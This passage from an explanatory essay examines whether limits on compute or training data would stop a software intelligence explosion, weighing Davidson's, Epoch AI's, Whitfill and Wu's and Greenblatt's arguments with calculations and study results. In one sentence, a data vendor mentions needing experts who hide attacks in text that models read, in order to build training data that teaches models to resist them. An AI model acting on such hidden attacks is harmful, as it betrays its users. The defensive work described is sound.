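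Applying this to the follow-up's median of 1.2 would be unfair, because that figure already includes an allowance for fixed compute. But the allowance is small. Forethought cut *r* from 4 to 3 at that step, although the same model gives researchers and compute equal weight. If the number of useful experiments had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, equal weight would mean cutting *r* to 2. Repeating the remaining adjustments in proportion then gives about 0.8, and progress slows down. Forethought made the smaller cut because, it argues, the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs kept growing too, so laboratories never became able to run more such experiments and would lose less when compute stopped growing.

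### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their 27 observations each covered one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of renting processors and the compute available for research. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

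In the first version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, laboratories increased their use of it so much that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other, in which case there is no ceiling.

Their second version counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than compute. Those runs had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a larger share of their money on compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

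The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the laboratories, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changed, even though that number is the key input in the second version. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

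Whitfill and Wu's theoretical result is more useful. If the elasticity is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. They find this condition fairly implausible, so whether an explosion can happen depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

### Davidson's replies

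Davidson answered the objection in a research note for Forethought. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. A figure for American manufacturing, which critics at Epoch AI had used as an example, implies a ceiling of about six times. Davidson thinks such figures are weak evidence about AI research. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also don't cover what happens when workers become smarter, only when a firm has more of them. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one.

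These are good reasons to distrust the estimates from manufacturing, but they don't show that the true elasticity is higher. Davidson also argues directly that it is. Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use whatever they have most of, and automated researchers might reorganise their work in days. Some ways of improving AI, such as better prompting or tools, need little compute, and only one of them has to work. Davidson finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times the present pace, given how much an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could do to improve experiments.

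The most important reply is that research depends on how many experiments can be run, rather than on the amount of compute itself. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A critic can answer that research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, and that more efficient training doesn't provide more of those. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. He adds that the number of experiments the world could run near the largest size has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed down,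 but it did not.

The second response is weaker than it looks. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured software progress came from larger training runs, which increased the transformer's advantage. In that case, progress could have continued with fewer large experiments, but this source of progress would end once training runs stopped growing.

Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't prevent the early stages of an explosion but might well stop it after efficiency had risen by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. The note gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could, within a year, bring gains equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute.

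### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI thinks earlier estimates of *r* contain two large errors that bias it in opposite directions. The estimates assumed that software improved threefold a year, but tenfold now looks closer to the truth. Correcting this would roughly double *r* if growth in research effort stayed the same, since tenfold is about 3.3 doublings and threefold about 1.6. The estimates also credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which made *r* too high. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that limited compute would prevent an explosion, but doesn't rule one out.

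It also puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in a year at about 15%. That is within Davidson's range, so the two sides disagree less about the odds than their conclusions suggest. Both also expect progress to speed up considerably when AI automates the research, but they differ over whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

The review's argument about training runs is weakest where progress comes from better data. Patel and Han's result suggests that data accounts for most of the gains in the first stage of training, at least for small models. If laboratories can keep improving their data or practice tasks without larger training runs, the limit on compute matters less, though data could also be limited.

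### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Historical records can't easily separate the effects of researchers and compute, because laboratories increased both together. Epoch AI therefore suggests testing how a compute shortage affects software progress. A laboratory could randomly give some teams a tenth of the usual compute and compare what teams discover over a year. If the teams with less compute discovered nearly as much as the others, Davidson's case would be much stronger. The test would still provide little evidence about teams with thousands of times as many researchers, which might either waste less compute or wait longer for it.

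Epoch AI also proposes repeating comparisons like Gundlach and colleagues' with larger models. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10^19 operations, far fewer than leading models use, so their results may not hold for those models. Only a few companies could afford to repeat such experiments at full size, and none has much commercial reason to train a leading model with outdated methods. Medium-sized experiments would cost far less and could at least show whether the advantage of newer methods keeps growing.

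Eth and Davidson want AI companies to measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders. This could give early warning that efficiency is doubling in less and less time. Estimating *r* on fixed hardware would also require the companies to report how much compute they use for experiments and for training, since both amounts are still growing.

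## Would a shortage of data stop that improvement?

Estimates of *r* are based on records from years when people wrote most of the text and built most of the practice tasks that AI systems learned from. If AI systems overtake those people, good data may become harder to get, and the estimates may be too high. Tom Davidson concluded in a September 2026 paper for Forethought that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

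Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer short of quantity needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A developer short of quality needs better examples of skills that already appear in its data. A developer short of coverage has no examples of a skill, such as operating a machine in a factory. The table gives his view of three phases of AI progress.

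| Phase | What may run short | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to match people at AI research | All three, especially records of how researchers work | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality and coverage | Probably no more than twice as long, and still accelerating |
| Spread to other work | Coverage | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

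### Does progress need ever more data?

Training sets have grown more than twofold a year, which can't continue on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson replies that software can improve without this growth, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

He is right about experiments, but the claim about progress is hasty. Researchers measure software progress by how much compute a capability takes, which can fall without any saving in data. For example, if a new method gets the same skill from a model a tenth of the size, training on the same text takes a tenth of the compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the experiment on training data with Han, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from less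 data. Patel also calculates from a standard formula that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error, so making models bigger would close little of the gap with people.

An explosion could still happen with the data developers already have. But if past gains came mostly from better data, forecasts that extend those gains depend on the data continuing to improve.

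Davidson also concedes that *r* would be half as large if half of past software progress depended on larger training runs. He thinks this could very plausibly block an explosion, and he counts it as a shortage of compute because compute is what stays fixed.

### Data better than the best people can make

Developers have improved their data mainly by filtering text, paying experts and reusing existing software. These methods all draw on what people already know, so they can't raise the quality of the data much above that of the best human work. Davidson calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling".

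Above that level, AI systems have to make better examples themselves. A model can think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result, much as AlphaGo Zero did with its own searches. This takes compute, which is scarce in an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson expects this method to work because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already write tasks that they can check but not solve, and a model that solves one produces data that no person could have written.

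The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress came from better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data brought about 3.6 doublings of training efficiency over six years, and better methods about 1.9. If data now improved at half its former rate, the same total progress would take roughly 1.5 times as long. It would take roughly twice as long if data improved at a quarter of its former rate, and 2.9 times as long if data stopped improving altogether. Davidson's limit of about twofold is therefore consistent with a severe slowdown in data improvement, but not with a complete halt. The figures come from small models and cover only the first stage of training. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes further tests to measure how much of the software gain comes from data.

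Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more optimistic. In a debate with Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he argued that the text used in pre-training improved mostly because researchers learned to select and process it. Automated researchers could continue that work without hiring experts. This is a good reason to expect further gains from existing text, but selection can't produce examples better than the best in the collection.

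Davidson adds that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. The new proofs of 2026 support this for mathematics, but they provide little evidence about work that is hard to score.

### Methods that nobody has written about

Davidson dates the start of an explosion to when a company's AI systems, working alone, could make about as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. He expects those systems to be far faster and more numerous than the humans, but worse at learning from a few examples. They would make up for this by learning from the huge amount that people have written about current methods. For example, a model's training data covers the transformer in many tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as in the paper that introduced it.

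A newly invented method has no such literature. AI systems could therefore match people on today's methods, invent better ones, and then fall behind people again because they don't understand their own inventions well enough. Davidson calls this setback a "paradigm tax". Developers would either accept it or avoid promising methods, and either choice would slow progress.

New programming languages give some idea of how much a shortage of data might hurt performance. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four older models on the same hard problems in nine languages. The models solved 59% to 89% of them in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages, and at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which were so new that there was little code to learn from. Gleam and MoonBit resemble ordinary languages, so the lack of examples probably explains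 most of the gap. Further training on the little public code available raised the score to about 15%, and a refinement of that method raised it above 25%.

Stronger models also do badly when they have only a language's manual to learn from. In *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), the best models solved all 80 problems in Python but no more than 11% in any of five deliberately strange languages. In one of them, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

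Agents did much better when they could practise. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let agents write files, run programs as often as they liked and reuse earlier work in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%. Both often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly in the unfamiliar language. When this method was banned in the language Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27.

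Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strongest agents' approach to weaker ones, using written advice either alone or with a small library of working Python code. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each weaker agent solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
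| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

This supports Davidson's claim that AI systems couldn't teach their successors a new method just by writing a paper about it. It also suggests that teaching the method could take little work, because two of the three agents needed only a small library, not a million tutorials. But the problems were simple ones, such as sorting a list of numbers, and the agents already knew how to solve them in Python. Learning when a new training method works, and why it sometimes fails, would probably take more than helper code.

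Developers can also have a model write the missing literature. *Continually self-improving AI (2026)* describes turning a small set of documents into 455 million tokens of varied text. Training on that text improved a model's accuracy 80% as much as letting it consult the documents would have. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is about 70,000 times as large, so a developer could do this for thousands of new methods. *It's All Training (2026)* reports that small models trained on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles were accurate on facts after training on 10 to 140 times less text than usual.

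Both results concern material that people had already explained well. The inventor of a method may not understand it well enough to write good lessons. Davidson points out that people understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI systems might need many experiments to understand a new method that well, which would take computing time from the search for the next one.

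### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson's main argument is that these problems slow every step of progress by about the same proportion. In an example from Forethought, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a shortage of data, the two steps would take six months and a month and a half. Both take 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first.

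The arithmetic is correct as long as the handicap stays constant. At *r* = 1.2, the simple formula makes each doubling of software efficiency take 0.89 times as long as the last. A handicap that grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.89} \approx 1.12$$

with each doubling, or about 12%, cancels the acceleration exactly. The table shows the length of each doubling in days, starting from 30 days without a handicap.

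| Doubling | No handicap | Constant 50% | Starts at 50%, grows 12% per doubling | Starts at 50%, grows 20% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 27 | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 | 45 | 51 |
| 4 | 21 | 32 | 45 | 55 |
| 5 | 19 | 28 | 45 | 59 |

In the fourth column, the handicap makes the first doubling take 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, and the fifth doubling 2.4 times as long. A handicap that grows steadily has the same effect as a lower *r*, and growth of 12% per doubling is equivalent to lowering *r* from 1.2 to 1.

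The margin is much smaller in Forethought's own simulation. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so a handicap growing by about 3% per doubling would be enough to stop the doublings from getting faster. After ten doublings, the handicap would be only about a third larger than at the start. A higher *r* leaves more room. In Davidson's example, where one step takes four months and the next takes one month, the second would still be shorter if the handicap grew nearly fourfold between them.

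Nobody has measured whether the handicap would stay constant. Davidson argues that once AI has passed the best human work, no later step can draw on human data either, so the handicap is no greater at the second step than at the first. That is plausible for data quality. He also describes a more favourable possibility, in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the level of the best human work. Past progress would then already include this slowdown. Once AI passed that level, the slowdown would end and *r* would rise.

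The argument is weaker for new methods, because they often build on one another. A researcher working on the tenth invention may have to understand the previous nine, none of which the human literature covers. The handicap could therefore grow at first, and could later shrink as AI systems get better at learning from a few examples. Davidson expects it to disappear once they no longer depend on human writing to master a method. Researchers could test this on a small scale by inventing a series of methods, each depending on the last, and measuring how much practice a model needs to master each one.

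A reader of the paper raised a more basic objection in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. The reader argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson replied to a similar point that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that without them AI systems could rely on constant testing and a great deal of thinking. Both sides may be partly right, since that much testing and thinking would use computing power that the explosion needs.

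### A thousand people for four months

An AI system that had learned AI research during an intelligence explosion would still know little about how an insurance office or a hospital ward runs. Davidson expects that by then it would need no more experience than a person does to learn a new job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which it claims would yield 300 years of experience per job within four months.

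The figure is right, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year is 333 person-years, or about 667,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $100 million per job, but many people could record work they were already doing, which would cost much less.

An emergency that happens once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times in these recordings. But no recording would last longer than four months, so none would show both a decision and its consequences five years later. The proposal fits jobs that many people do in similar ways and where results come quickly, such as bookkeeping, customer support and handling insurance claims. It fits less well for farming, which requires seeing whole seasons, or for choosing which drugs to develop. Some jobs have fewer than 1,000 people in them, and Davidson accepts that AI would learn highly specific roles more slowly,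 by following the one person who does the job.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the shortage is much deeper, because more efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. The web contains plenty of advice on negotiating but few records of negotiations, and a model can write good advice about a board game that it plays badly. Some data doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can record customers' reactions to a new product before someone offers it to them.

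Davidson can reply to the first point that the recordings could be made. The second is harder to answer, because AI systems would have to try things in the real world and wait for the results, as Waymo and drug developers do. A system that learns quickly would need fewer attempts, but each would take just as long.

The plan also depends on finding an efficient learning method inside a data centre and then using it elsewhere. Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method can learn both games. Developers created the transformer for language and later used it for images, sound and robots. Human brains evolved to help people survive on the savannah, yet they can learn physics. AI companies could test whether a learning method carries over by developing it on some digital tasks and trying it on very different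 ones, along with a few real jobs.

Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which learning method was best without realistic problems to try it on. They might choose the method that did best on tests that left out whatever makes real work difficult. Testing on real jobs would reveal the mistake, but the company would then have to revise the method and try again. Davidson's examples are also all successes. Programs mastered chess and Go through self-play, but self-play has not made driving as easy to learn. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions self-driving cars as a case where safety and practical limits slowed learning.

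### Companies that keep their data

Many of the necessary records belong to companies that may refuse to share them. If a firm's advantage comes from how it works, an AI trained on its records could help its competitors. Companies that sell AI to businesses now often promise never to train on customers' data.

Davidson thinks an AI company could afford to pay a firm more for its data than the firm could ever earn from it. But Forethought also gives an example in which such deals fail. Three sandwich firms earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 per firm. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third firm controls the scarce data and takes $4, leaving $1 for the other two to share. Each firm would therefore prefer to be the only one that doesn't sell, and no two want to sell without the third. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

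A more promising arrangement is for the AI company to train a separate model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, though the model learns more slowly than it would from many firms' records. Employees might still resist training their replacements, and privacy law could delay some deals. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because a firm that refuses to use AI will struggle once a rival adopts it. His estimate of one year covers only competitive industries, so it doesn't apply to much of government or to a hospital with no competitor nearby.

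Reed expects organisations with valuable data to have more power than they realise. If they refused to share it, AI companies could collect their own by running businesses whose workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but building factories and finding customers would be slow and expensive.

### Records of long projects

Shortages during and after an explosion matter only if AI can first take over AI research, and a lack of data could delay that considerably. If an AI system has to learn from complete records of six-month projects, including the failed experiments and discarded code that published papers leave out, each record will take six months to make. Even if each researcher worked alone, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers could record at most 1,000 such projects in six months. If those records turned out to lack something important, a second set would take another six months.

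Reed told Transformer that many small setbacks of this kind could lengthen the process by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, said that a shortage of experts already limited this work. For instance, the company needs people who are very good at hiding attacks in the text that models read in order to train models to resist them, and there are few such people. Recordings of experts at work are also likely to be too unstructured for current training methods.

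Greenblatt disagrees about how much the experts matter. In the debate on Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that practice tasks had improved mainly because developers learned which ones to build and used AI to help build them. He guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that a company can depend on something it spends little on, but his comparison doesn't show that expert data is as hard to replace as oil.

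Much of AI research is also easy to practise without long recordings. Greenblatt suggests having a model train hundreds of small models, with a reward for reaching a given error sooner, or having it find bugs planted in a training program. He expects the skills to carry over to larger projects. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons gives this some support, since such growth would be surprising if models first had to see whole projects of the same length. But laboratories may have private recordings that helped, and models still do worse on research that is hard to score.

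Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to check is deciding what to do in very large experiments, because a laboratory can run only a few. Recording more researchers wouldn't help much, since they would all be working on the same few experiments. Laboratories could train smaller models to get more attempts, but they would have to accept a weaker final model or find better ways to predict what happens at full size.

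Davidson concedes that data may significantly delay this first phase. Whether it does depends on how well models apply what they learn from practice tasks to different work, and on how hard it is to collect data for work where that learning doesn't transfer. Greenblatt's median date for fully automated AI research is 2031, which leaves several years to collect that data. A delay would not necessarily slow the later phases. If laboratories kept adding computers while they collected the data, the resulting hardware overhang could make the explosion more abrupt.
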